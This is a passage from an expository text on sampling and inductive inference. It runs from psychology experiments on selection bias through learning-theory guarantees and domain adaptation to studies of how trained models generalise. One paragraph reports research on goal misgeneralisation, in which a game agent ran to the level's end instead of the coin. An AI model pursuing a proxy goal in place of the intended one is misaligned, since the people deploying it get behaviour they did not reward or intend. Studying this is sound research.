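The model's figure is 0.59 for three balls from the mostly blue box. For the mostly yellow box, the figure is 0.40 after one ball, 0.12 after two and 0.03 after three. Across eight conditions, the average number of squeezes closely followed the model's figures, with a correlation of 0.97.

That close fit does not show that infants make this particular calculation, because the model is one of many that could have been chosen. In *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, Davis and Marcus (2014) counted more than 7,560 reasonable Bayesian models of the same experiment, which differ in the hypotheses they let the infant consider. The differences in squeezing between groups do not depend on any model, but each group had only 15 to 17 infants. Gweon and colleagues leave open whether infants work out how the experimenter is choosing or start by assuming that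 adults choose things for a reason.

Adults can make similar inferences when no person chooses the examples. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (2019), Hayes, Banner and colleagues ran four experiments based on a task that Chris Lawson and Charles Kalish published in 2009. In the first, 100 students played scientists on an unexplored island and saw 20 small birds, all with "plaxium blood". Half the students learned that the expedition only had time to sample small birds, and the other half learned that it had sampled only animals that tested positive for plaxium. They all then estimated how common plaxium was in sparrows, pigeons, owls, ostriches, mice and lizards.

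If the expedition sampled only small birds, the absence of owls from the sample is no evidence about whether owls have plaxium. But if it sampled any animal with plaxium, owls that had it should have turned up. Students who knew the animals had been selected for having plaxium generalised less widely than those who knew that only small birds had been sampled, as Lawson and Kalish had found before. The results were about 14 times as probable if the selection method made a difference as if it made none. Some students also saw five other animals without plaxium, including a crow and a frog. This made the small-birds group much more cautious about generalising, but had no clear effect on the other group, who had apparently already inferred from the absence of such animals that they lacked plaxium.

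In the second experiment, 225 people recruited online saw small rocks from an imaginary planet that contained plaxium. The explanation of how the rocks were chosen was either that a robot's claw could pick up only small rocks or that its camera picked out rocks with plaxium. After two rocks, the explanation made no clear difference to what people expected of large rocks. It made a difference after six rocks and a larger one after twelve. This is reasonable, because two small rocks in a row could easily be chance.

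Hayes and colleagues also predicted that people would draw weaker conclusions from the absence of large rocks if they knew that large rocks were rare. The third experiment, with 789 people, did not support this prediction, and neither did three variations on it. Participants had learned from a short text and a picture that one size outnumbered the other by six to one. In the fourth experiment, Hayes and colleagues raised the ratio to about 25 to 1 and added a picture of the two sizes stacked in columns. The 423 participants then behaved largely as predicted.

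An expedition that takes only animals with plaxium will never bring back a small bird without it, so 20 small birds with plaxium don't show how common plaxium is among small birds. The model that Hayes and colleagues fitted to the results allowed for this, but the students who knew about the plaxium test seemed to do so much less. Although they had noticed that the sample lacked owls, they missed that it also lacked small birds without plaxium.

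Beliefs about how examples were chosen also affect how much people value variety among them. Most people are more convinced that all mammals have a property if lions and cows share it than if lions and tigers do, which psychologists call the *diversity effect*. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) told half of 184 people that someone had chosen the examples to illustrate the variety of living things with the property, and the other half that a student had found them by opening a book at random pages. Both groups found dogs, rats and whales better evidence about mammals than rabbits, raccoons and squirrels, but the difference was smaller in the random-pages group.

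This makes sense, because a helpful person who could have mentioned whales but offers only rabbits, raccoons and squirrels is hinting that whales lack the property. If the same three animals come from random pages, the selection is a coincidence. The random-pages group was also readier to generalise overall, with an average rating of 5.2 out of 7 compared with 4.3 in the other group. But its members had seen some very odd arguments in between, such as one from chickens, condors and coconuts to all mammals, which may have made an argument from rabbits and squirrels look unusually good.

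### Overlooking what is out of sight

Other psychologists have found people much less alert to selection. Klaus Fiedler thinks we are quite good at summarising the sample in front of us but poor at asking where it came from, a weakness he calls metacognitive myopia. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2000, people searched a card index to find out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. Some looked up women by test result and others by diagnosis.

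Suppose that 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, and that a test is positive for 8 of them and for 95 of the other 990. Then 8 of the 103 women with positive tests have cancer, or about 8 per cent. Someone who looks through the positive tests will find roughly that share. Someone who searches by diagnosis might take the records of ten women with cancer and ten without it, and find eight positive tests in the first group and one in the second. In this sample, 8 of the 9 women with positive tests have cancer, or 89 per cent.

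Fiedler's participants who searched by diagnosis gave estimates that were far too high and close to the proportions in their own samples. They had chosen how many cards to take from each group, so they could have known that cancer was less common than in their samples. In the example, each card without cancer represents 99 women and each card with cancer represents one. Weighting the cards accordingly lowers the estimate to about 7 per cent.

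In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) told participants exactly how the numbers they saw were selected. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the more accurately they estimated the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin.

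In one round, the first number was 150. Participants who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be 50, 70 or 90, so the best guess was 70 for each, which gives

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110.

The four visible numbers average 130. The 74 participants gave an average estimate of 119, almost halfway between the two figures. Another 38 people, who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, gave an average estimate of 110.

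Few individuals made half the correction. Enke could identify a consistent method for about half the participants, and 87 per cent of those either allowed fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them altogether. Telling people the right answer after each of the early rounds did not help.

Nearly 80 per cent of participants gave the right answer when Enke asked what numbers below or above 100 would average, so arithmetic was not the main cause of the mistake. When he made the visible numbers harder to add up, more people forgot about the hidden ones, though any hidden number was still always 70. An on-screen reminder to pay attention to the hidden numbers reduced the average error from 50 to 30 per cent of what it would be if everyone ignored them. Many people ignored the hidden numbers even when the computer had hidden them at random. Enke concludes that the hidden numbers never came to mind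 for many participants, although some still made the mistake after the reminder. He expects selection to be much harder to allow for outside the laboratory.

Investors who study other people's results see returns only from projects that someone chose to invest in. In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2022) found that people who learned from such records neglected this selection and became too optimistic.

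### Why the experiments disagree

The findings disagree partly because the researchers defined success differently. Hayes and colleagues asked whether two groups who saw the same evidence would reach different conclusions. Enke measured how far each person was from the right answer. His participants made about half the necessary correction on average, so if he had instead compared them with people who saw the same four numbers picked at random, he would probably have found that selection made a difference. The averages in the plaxium experiments could similarly combine people who considered the selection carefully with people who ignored it.

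It also matters whether people know the selection rule. The infants could see the box, and the people who judged the rocks had to pass a test on how the robot worked. Readers of news or product reviews seldom know what an editor or a website left out. But knowing the rule is not enough, since Enke's participants knew theirs too.

The questions participants were asked may explain more of the difference between the studies. Hayes and colleagues asked about owls, lizards and large rocks, which were missing from the sample, so participants had to think about why they were missing. Enke asked for an average, which participants could calculate from the numbers on the screen. Fiedler's participants could also get an answer directly from their cards. Enke's hint and the columns of rocks both worked by drawing attention to information that people already had.

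If this is right, the newcomer who met thirty friendly dogs in the park might reason well if someone asked her about the dogs that never go there. If no one asked, she would probably judge the neighbourhood's dogs by the ones she had met.

### Samples that people cut short themselves

In all these experiments except Fiedler's, someone else decided what the participants would see. In ordinary life, people mostly choose what to try, and what they have seen so far affects what they see next. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March described a consequence of this that they called the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. It works like this:

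1. Someone tries something good and, by bad luck, gets a bad result.
2. They conclude that it is worse than it is.
3. They therefore avoid it.
4. Since they avoid it, they get no more results, and nothing corrects their belief.

Good luck does not have the same lasting effect, because a person who gets an unusually good meal at a poor restaurant goes back and learns that the food is usually worse.

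Suppose that 70 per cent of the meals at a café are good, and 100 newcomers to the town try it. Those whose first meal is bad never return, and the others eat there ten times in total. About 30 people will have had a single bad meal. The other 70 will have had a good first meal and nine more, of which 6.3 are good on average, so about 73 per cent of their meals will have been good. If everyone judges the café by their own meals, their average estimate of the share of good meals will be 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 0, or about 51 per cent. If all 100 had eaten there ten times regardless of their first meal, the average estimate would be 70 per cent, and only about five people would have had more bad meals than good ones.

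The meals themselves are an unbiased sample. The newcomers ate 730 meals (70 × 10 + 30), of which about 511, or 70 per cent, were good. The average opinion is too low because it gives a person with one meal as much weight as a person with ten. The newcomers could correct the error by pooling their meals but not by taking a vote, and an online rating with one review per customer is more like a vote.

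Denrell later applied the same idea to our impressions of people. Someone who makes a bad first impression on a stranger may never get a chance to correct it, but a colleague at the next desk will get many. We should therefore expect more lasting mistakes about people we can avoid, and most of those mistakes will be unfavourable.

The hot stove effect occurs only when people stop gathering experience. Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis showed in 2018 that people can also keep a false belief while still gathering experience. They called this a *learning trap*. In their experiments, people decided whether to approach or avoid artificial bees, some of which were dangerous.

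Suppose that only bees with both stripes and double wings sting. A person who has been stung may notice the stripes and decide to avoid all striped bees. Nothing stings her again, so her later experience always agrees with her rule. But if both kinds of wing are equally common, half the striped bees are harmless, and she will never find this out because she approaches only plain ones. Rich and Gureckis found that people were more likely to settle on such one-feature rules if they learned about a bee only when they approached it than if they learned about every bee. Several changes to the task that should have helped people abandon these rules had little effect.

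How soon people stop gathering information also affects how strongly they feel about what they have found. In experiments that Johannes Prager, Joachim Krueger and Klaus Fiedler published in 2018, people read a stranger's traits one at a time. If allowed to stop whenever they felt ready to judge, those who stopped earliest formed the strongest impressions. People tend to stop when the first few traits agree with one another, so a very short sample is often misleadingly consistent.

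People's reasons for sampling also affect how they sample. Cao and Scheibehenne (2025), in *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, cite evidence that people with an interest in the outcome tend to stop after early bad news, while people without one sample more widely and systematically. In their own experiment, participants saw a bar chart of a product's star ratings and could click on the bars to reveal the scores of 10 or 20 individual reviews. They then estimated the average score. The 145 people in the final analysis made 11 or 12 per cent of their clicks on the rarest category when it contained only 1 per cent of the ratings.

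Oversampling rare reviews can be reasonable, because with ten clicks a single look at the rarest category already uses 10 per cent of the sample, and someone who never looks cannot know how bad the one-star reviews are. Oversampling a rare group does no harm if one weights the results afterwards, and the bar chart showed the weights. Participants adjusted their estimates partway towards the true average, but were still off by about 9 per cent.

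### Bad reasoning and bad luck

When a person reports her sample faithfully but is wrong about the domain, whether the fault lies in her reasoning or her luck depends on what she knew about the selection. The islander had no idea that her water was unusual, and observing it more carefully would not have told her. Enke's participants knew that the computer was hiding numbers and which ones it would hide. They therefore had a defeater for the average on the screen and didn't use it, even though the mistake cost them money. Their expected earnings from the estimates were €6.33, compared with €10.32 for people who saw the best guess for each hidden number on the screen.

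One can still defend the habit behind the mistake, because the average of a fair sample is a good estimate when a person knows nothing else about the domain, and nobody has time to consider everything they have not seen. Campbell and Franklin advise trusting a sample until there is a positive reason for doubt. That advice supports the habit in most cases, but not here, because the rule of the game was a positive reason for doubt. Fiedler's participants are harder to excuse than investors who study other people's results, because the participants had skewed the sample themselves.

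The diner who never goes back is a different case, since leaving may be her best choice. Suppose she starts out thinking that every possible share of good meals is equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, after one bad meal the chance that the next one is good is 1/3. If 60 per cent of the meals next door are good and she has only one more evening in town, she should eat next door. Her low opinion of the café is false, but she made no mistake in reasoning. If the shares of good meals really are spread evenly, cafés that serve a visitor a bad first meal serve good ones a third of the time on average. Gaël Le Mens and Denrell proved in 2011 that even people who process their information perfectly and know how they came by it will make systematic errors like this if they seek good results as well as the truth.

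It would be a mistake for her to be as sure after one meal as after ten. A chance of 1/3 is low enough to justify eating next door but too high to justify telling her friends that the café is always terrible. If she is moving to the town for twenty years, she has much more to gain from a second visit, because she could keep going back if the café turns out to be good.

The person who avoids striped bees has a harder problem, because she may have hundreds of observations and no bad ones since the first. Unlike the islander, though, she created the gap in her experience herself, and she knows that she has not gone near a striped bee since one stung her. This gives her some reason to doubt her rule. Testing it herself would risk another sting, but she could watch a beekeeper handle striped bees instead.

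## What mathematical guarantees for machine learning assume

A person who avoids striped bees after one sting has made a rule from an example. Computers also make rules from examples, and mathematicians have proved limits on how often some of these rules will be wrong about new cases. The proofs assume that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

In *supervised learning*, a program receives examples labeled with the right answers and looks for a rule that also gives the right answers for new cases. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) imagines a conservation project to count the sea bass in a coastal river. An underwater camera photographs whatever swims past, and software measures the brightness of each picture and the size of the main object in it. The staff label some pictures "sea bass" or "not sea bass". The program then compares candidate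 rules, such as "sea bass if the object fills a tenth of the picture", and picks one that fits the labels.

A rule's *training error* is the share of the labelled pictures it gets wrong. Its *true error* is the probability that it will get a new picture wrong. The staff care about the true error, but they can observe only the training error.

The *training distribution* is the probability distribution that the labelled examples come from. Here it covers both which pictures the camera takes and what they show. The standard theory assumes that every picture, past or future, is an independent draw from this one distribution. The labelled pictures are then a random sample of all the pictures the rule will ever be applied to.

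### A guarantee for a million rules

Suppose first that the staff have only one rule, which they chose before labelling any pictures. Each picture scores 1 if the rule gets it wrong and 0 if the rule gets it right. The training error is the average of these n independent scores, and the expected value of each score is the true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the training error differs from the true error by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 pictures, the probability that they differ by three percentage points or more is less than one in 30 million.

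But the program picks its rule after seeing the labels, and a rule can fit them by luck. If a thousand rules all guess by tossing coins, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one of them gets ten pictures out of ten right. The guarantee therefore has to cover every rule the program might pick. Let H be the set of candidate rules and |H| the number of rules in it. The probability that at least one rule misses by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2|H|e^(−2nε²). If we set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε, we get the basic guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every rule in H is within

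√((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

of its training error. For a million rules, 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, this is √((13.8 + 3.7)/20,000), or about 3 percentage points. The table gives the margin for other cases, again with δ = 0.05.

| Candidate rules | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 points | 1.4 points | 0.14 points |
| 1 million | 30 points | 3.0 points | 0.30 points |
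| 1 trillion | 40 points | 4.0 points | 0.40 points |

Adding rules widens the margin only slightly, because the formula contains only the logarithm of their number. If the program picks the rule with the lowest training error, that rule's true error will exceed that of the best rule in the set by at most twice the margin. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a smaller figure, √(ln|H|/(2n)), for the average over many possible samples, which is 2.6 points here.

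### Where the proof uses the sampling assumption

Adding the probabilities is valid for any events, so the proof needs the sampling assumption only for Hoeffding's inequality, where it serves two purposes.

The assumption that training examples and future cases come from the same distribution makes the training error an estimate of the rule's error on future cases. If a camera runs all year but all the labelled pictures are from June, the training error will be close to the rule's error in June, which may differ from its error over the whole year. More June pictures will only bring the training error closer to the June error.

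Also, n counts only independent examples. If the camera takes a hundred almost identical pictures of each fish, 10,000 pictures show only 100 fish, and the margin for a million rules is about 30 points instead of 3.

Suppose the assumption holds, the chosen rule has a training error of 5 per cent, and the staff conclude that its true error is at most 8 per cent. Their belief is well supported but can still be false, because their sample may have been among the 5 per cent for which the bound fails. If the assumption does not hold, the belief can be false for a reason that δ does not cover. The staff may have good grounds for the assumption, such as years of steady conditions in the river, but those grounds are themselves inductive. The guarantee resembles Williams and Stove's claim that most large samples match their domain, except that the fair draw is a stated premise of the guarantee.

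Like Hacking, Sterkenburg warns that a procedure being right 95 per cent of the time does not make each of its conclusions 95 per cent probable. Moving from the guarantee to a belief about one particular rule requires a further argument. The statistician Ronald Fisher would have said that either the two errors are close or something very improbable has happened, while Neyman would have said that people who always act as if the errors are close will rarely go wrong.

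### No free lunch

In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results that seem to rule out such guarantees. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate these *no-free-lunch theorems* with an example. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings, and a program predicts each time whether it will be tasty or nasty, using only the results of earlier mornings. There are eight possible sequences of results and 128 possible programs. Every program makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every program is therefore wrong half the time on average, including one that always predicts the opposite of what happened before.

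Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he never justified treating all possibilities as equally likely, and that doing so amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. It is the same assumption as treating every colouring of a million balls as equally likely.

They accept a weaker claim, which needs no such assumption. Any method that uses only the data does badly in some situation where another method does well. But they point out that many standard methods use more than the data. The sea bass program also needs a set of candidate rules, which people have to supply. Its guarantee is only that the rule it picks will be nearly as good as the best one in that set. A program that picked the rule with the *most* training errors would end up with nearly the worst one. So there is good reason to prefer the sea bass program,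 even though neither program works in every situation.

The guarantee is consistent with the theorems because it limits the gap between training error and true error, not the size of either. If a coin toss decided each label, every rule would have a true error of 50 per cent. With a million rules and 10,000 pictures, the training errors would very probably all lie between 47 and 53 per cent, and the staff would see that none of the rules was any good.

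### Whether learning theory answers Hume

In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni argued that learning theory bears on the problem of induction, if we take that problem to be about how reliable inductive methods are. The theory gives definite answers about reliability, such as how many examples are enough for a given set of rules.

The main objection is that the answers rest on the sampling assumption, which Sterkenburg calls a kind of "uniformity of nature" assumption. Hume would ask what justifies it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same point about the choice of rules. Like Norton, they think each induction depends on local assumptions, but they admit that these assumptions need justification too, which soon leads back to Hume's problem.

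In 2008, Kevin Kelly and Conor Mayo-Wilson objected that Harman and Kulkarni had claimed too little for one important method. According to Sterkenburg, Harman and Kulkarni mentioned only that it is *consistent*, meaning that its error approaches the lowest possible as the number of examples grows without limit. When there are only countably many possible cases, a program that memorises its examples and answers "no" to everything else is also consistent, though it never generalises. The method Harman and Kulkarni discussed also has guarantees for samples of a fixed size, which are much more useful.

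A reliabilist could still reply, as Van Cleve did, that people may be justified in using the method if the draws really are independent and come from one distribution. That reply does not help the staff decide whether to trust the rule after they move the camera.

### Simple sets of rules

The formula for a finite set gives no limit when there are infinitely many rules, but Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that many infinite sets have a similar guarantee. It depends on the set's *capacity*, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "sea bass if longer than t", one for each length t, but their capacity is one because no such rule can call the shorter of two fish a sea bass without also calling the longer one a sea bass. A guarantee that holds for every possible training distribution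 exists only if the capacity is finite.

Sterkenburg uses this to defend a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple theories. Anyone who wants the guarantee needs a simple set of rules, meaning one with low capacity, and so has a reason to keep the set simple even if the truth is complicated. But a simple set may contain no good rule.

A method that Vapnik and Chervonenkis called *structural risk minimisation* balances the two. Suppose the staff put 1,000 rules in one set and a million in another, and allow each set half of the 5 per cent risk. With 10,000 pictures, the margins are 2.4 and 3.0 points. To get the lowest upper limit on the true error, the program should choose a rule from the larger set only if its training error is more than about 0.6 points below that of the best rule in the smaller set. With 100 pictures, the difference would have to be more than 6 points.

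The guarantee is equally valid whichever 1,000 rules the staff put in the small set, as long as they choose them before seeing the labels. Someone who looks at the labels first and then puts a perfectly fitting rule in a small set of its own makes the same mistake as the person who listed the masses of ten emeralds after weighing them.

### Models that fit their data perfectly

Modern neural networks do not fit this theory well. A network with a million adjustable numbers, called weights, of 32 bits each can represent up to 2^32,000,000 rules. With 50,000 examples, the finite-set formula then gives a margin of about 1,500 percentage points, which is too large to place any limit on the error rate. Yet large networks often have almost no training error and still do well on new cases.

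Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why supposing that training can reach only a small part of this enormous set does not solve the puzzle. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the pictures in a standard collection random labels, and the networks learned those almost perfectly too. Their training error was close to zero, although they could predict new random labels no better than chance. If the networks could reach only a simple set of rules, they could not have fitted the random labels.

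Many computer scientists think that, among the rules that fit the data perfectly, training favours simple ones, such as smooth rules or rules with small weights. Some call this a pure form of Occam's razor, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that it is a different principle with the same name. The older theory connects the simplicity of a *set* of rules to small gaps between training and true error. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single rule, which also depends on the language used to describe it. Some newer guarantees give useful limits for large networks, but only if the rules that fit the data have short descriptions. That is an assumption about the data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues think we still need to explain why it holds. The world might be simple in the relevant way, or people might collect and organise data so that it contains simple patterns.

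Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the difficulty with whole numbers from 0 to 18. A function gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and a learner must predict what it gives for 0. Most people would guess 0, because f(x) = x fits. But f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, and it gives 9 for 0 if we divide the result by 19 and keep the remainder. Each function belongs to a set of only 361 similar ones, so the size of the set does not favour either. A learner also cannot get its preferences purely from experience of earlier problems, because generalising from old problems to new ones is itself learning from examples, and the no-free-lunch theorems apply to that too.

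Their answer starts from Solomonoff's mixture of all computable hypotheses, which gives more weight to those with shorter programs. They measure a program's length relative to everything the learner can already look up, so a program that uses a long table of climate records counts as short if the learner has the table on its disk. They prove that another predictor can do better than this mixture only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. The result holds even if the data are not drawn independently.

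But the guarantee only compares a predictor with other predictors and doesn't ensure that its predictions are right. If the islander could somehow reason this way, she could still be wrong about whether Russian rivers freeze, but a predictor that did much better would need information about Russia that she lacked.

### When the new cases differ

Suppose the staff now move the camera to another river. The distribution of new cases may differ from the training distribution in two ways. First, there may be a change in which cases occur, called *covariate shift*. For example, the new river may have more small fish and darker water, while a picture with a given fish size and brightness is as likely as before to show a sea bass. Second, there may be a change in what is true of the cases. The new river may contain another large, pale species, so that the kind of picture that usually showed a sea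 bass in the old river usually shows something else.

The kind of change depends on how we describe the cases. If the islander describes water only by where it is kept, what is true of water in a jar changes when she goes to Russia. If she also records the temperature, the facts about water at each temperature stay the same and only the temperatures change.

When only the mix of cases changes, the staff can try to correct for it by giving more weight to old pictures that resemble the new ones, as pollsters do with under-represented groups. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) constructed two cases, one in which this works very well and one in which it works very badly. Their example can be adapted to fish. Suppose that every length up to 100 centimetres is equally common in the old river. Fish under 70 centimetres are sea bass, those between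 70 and 90 are not, and those over 90 are. Every candidate rule has the form "sea bass if shorter than t". The best value of t is 70, which misclassifies only the fish over 90, a tenth of the total.

The new river has only fish over 90 centimetres. The old rule will reject them all, while a program that weights the old pictures to match the new river will accept them all. If the fish are sea bass, the program is always right and the old rule always wrong, and if they are another species, the reverse is true. Without labels, the new pictures would be the same in both cases.

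### A limit on the error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit that covers both kinds of change:

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½d + λ.

The number d measures how well one can tell the two distributions apart using the candidate rules. Any two rules disagree on some share of the old cases and some share of the new ones, and ½d is the largest difference between these shares for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error on old cases and error on new cases that any single rule achieves. In the proof, h is the chosen rule and h* is the rule that achieves this smallest sum.

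1. On a new case, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. So the error of h on new cases is at most the error of h* there plus the share of new cases on which they disagree.
2. By the definition of d, that share is at most ½d more than the share of old cases on which they disagree.
3. On an old case, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. So the share of old cases on which they disagree is at most the sum of their errors there.
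4. Adding these up gives the error of h on old cases, plus ½d, plus both errors of h*, which together make λ.

For example, suppose the chosen rule misclassifies 5 per cent of pictures from the old river, ½d is 8 points, and the best joint rule misclassifies 2 per cent of the old pictures and 3 per cent of the new ones. The chosen rule then misclassifies at most 18 per cent of the new pictures. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that later limits of this kind generally have the same three parts.

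The staff can estimate d without labelling any new pictures. They train a second program to guess which river each picture came from, using rules that mark where two candidate rules disagree. If the best such rule gets 45 per cent of the pictures from each river wrong, the estimate of d is 2 × (1 − 0.45 − 0.45), or 0.2, which adds 10 percentage points to the limit. If they have few pictures, they must also allow for chance.

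They cannot estimate λ in this way, because it includes an error on new cases, which nobody can measure without knowing the right answers. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives an extreme example of how much can depend on λ. Suppose the old river has only fish whose length is an odd number of millimetres, from 1 to 999, and none is a sea bass. The new river has only even lengths, from 2 to 1,000. A rule that rejects every fish makes no errors in the old river, and ½d is only 0.2 points for rules of the form "sea bass if shorter than t". If none of the new fish is a sea bass, λ is zero and the rule makes no errors in the new river either. If all of them are, λ is 100 per cent and the rule is always wrong there. Both cases even count as covariate shift, because no length occurs in both rivers.

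Without labels from the new river, no program can distinguish the two possibilities, and the more errors it makes under one, the fewer it makes under the other. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use this to prove that covariate shift and a small d do not guarantee the success of any such program. Covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either, but a small d and a small λ together are.

Nobody expects fish to alternate like this. Sapir (2025), in *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples*, argues that practical machine learning depends on assuming that similar cases usually have similar answers. With that assumption, the program would treat the even lengths like the odd ones, but the assumption is a belief about fish that does not come from the unlabelled pictures.

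Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues relied on background knowledge in the same way when they tested their theory on Amazon reviews. They trained programs to recognise favourable reviews of books, DVDs and other goods, then tested these programs on clothing reviews. They treated λ as negligible because words of praise mean much the same whatever the product. For books and DVDs, the estimate of d was too large for the limit to be numerically useful, but programs trained on the product types furthest from clothing made more mistakes.

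Estimating λ accurately would have required many labelled clothing reviews, and the researchers could have trained a program directly on those. For figures close to those in their experiment, the theory implies that once about 3,130 labelled clothing reviews are available, it is best to ignore the old reviews, however many there are.

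## How trained models perform outside their training conditions

The guarantees for the sea bass program hold only if new pictures come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Researchers have measured how real models perform when new cases differ, first with image classifiers and game-playing programs and more recently with language models. Language models are the networks behind chatbots, and they learn by predicting text. In many of the failures, two rules fitted the training data about equally well, and the model learned the one that works less well on different data.

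### Early results, 2019 to 2022

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs used to train and test programs that name the object in a picture. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test pictures, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same website, similar upload dates and the same instructions for the people who checked the labels. The programs' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures than on the original test set, and the best program dropped from 83 to 72 per cent. With so many pictures, chance could explain a difference of only a point or two.

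The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new pictures than older ones did, and the ranking hardly changed. This was evidence against the suspicion that researchers had spent years adjusting their models to the old test pictures, because the newest models would then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of the pictures they had gathered, the models scored almost as well as on the original test. A collection with few hard pictures gives little evidence of whether a rule recognises dogs in any picture or only in easy ones.

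Models that score equally well on an ordinary test can also perform very differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many models that do about equally well on new examples from the training distribution. Suppose every sea bass in the old river is long and silver, and every other fish is short and dark. Neither a rule based on length nor a rule based on colour makes any mistakes there. If the next river is full of young sea bass, which are short and silver, the length rule rejects them all and the colour rule accepts them all. The program may have learned one rule rather than the other because of the random numbers it started from.

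D'Amour and colleagues looked for this problem in models for photographs, medical images, language and health records. They trained each kind of model repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting numbers. The resulting models did equally well on ordinary tests but performed differently on *stress tests*, which measure performance on particular groups of cases or altered inputs.

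When a training procedure is underspecified, a sound model scores as well as the other models the procedure could produce, so an ordinary test cannot pick it out. Training data that favour the wrong rule cause a different problem. One program for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks helped it predict the diagnoses in its data, so a program that ignored them would have scored worse.

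The third example comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game with obstacles and enemies. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies.

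They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In training, the target had always been both yellow and a line, so either choice was consistent with the agent's experience.

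### Controlled distance from the training data

Companies publish little about what their leading language models were trained on, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model worked out a correct answer or recalled it. Some researchers therefore train small models on artificial data and control how much the test cases differ from the training examples.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models that learned rules about sequences of symbols. In some versions each symbol always played the same role, so a model could succeed by learning either the rule or the role of each symbol. The researchers then tested the models with the roles reversed. Models trained on only 100 symbols with fixed roles failed, but models trained on more symbols passed, even with fixed roles. This is probably because learning the rule becomes easier than memorising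 every symbol's role as the number of symbols grows.

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, tested a model on arithmetic formulas with up to six operations. The model saw 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a formula that produced them. The researchers measured how similar formulas were in structure and behaviour, so they could separate a change in how often familiar kinds of formula occurred from a test on kinds missing from training (an unobserved region). On the missing kinds, performance dropped by more than 30 per cent when the answers needed new structures. Each doubling of computing power improved performance by about the same small amount.

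*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning step by step. The models did well on problems like those in training and much worse when the task, length or format changed. Larger models did little better, and existing commercial-scale models showed the same pattern.

How far a problem is from the training data also depends on how a system divides it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) trained two kinds of model on expressions whose worked solutions were no longer than 595 tokens (words or parts of words), then tested them on expressions with longer solutions. A model that wrote one continuous solution became much less accurate. A *recursive* model, which solves each part of a problem in a separate call to itself, kept most of its accuracy because the parts were still similar in length to those in training. Its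 accuracy fell only on the longest problems, where some parts were longer than any in training.

### Unpublished problems and unfamiliar languages

Researchers can test large commercial models by writing new problems that nobody has published. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for a popular set of school mathematics questions. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new questions. Those models had probably seen some of the old questions, or close copies, in training.

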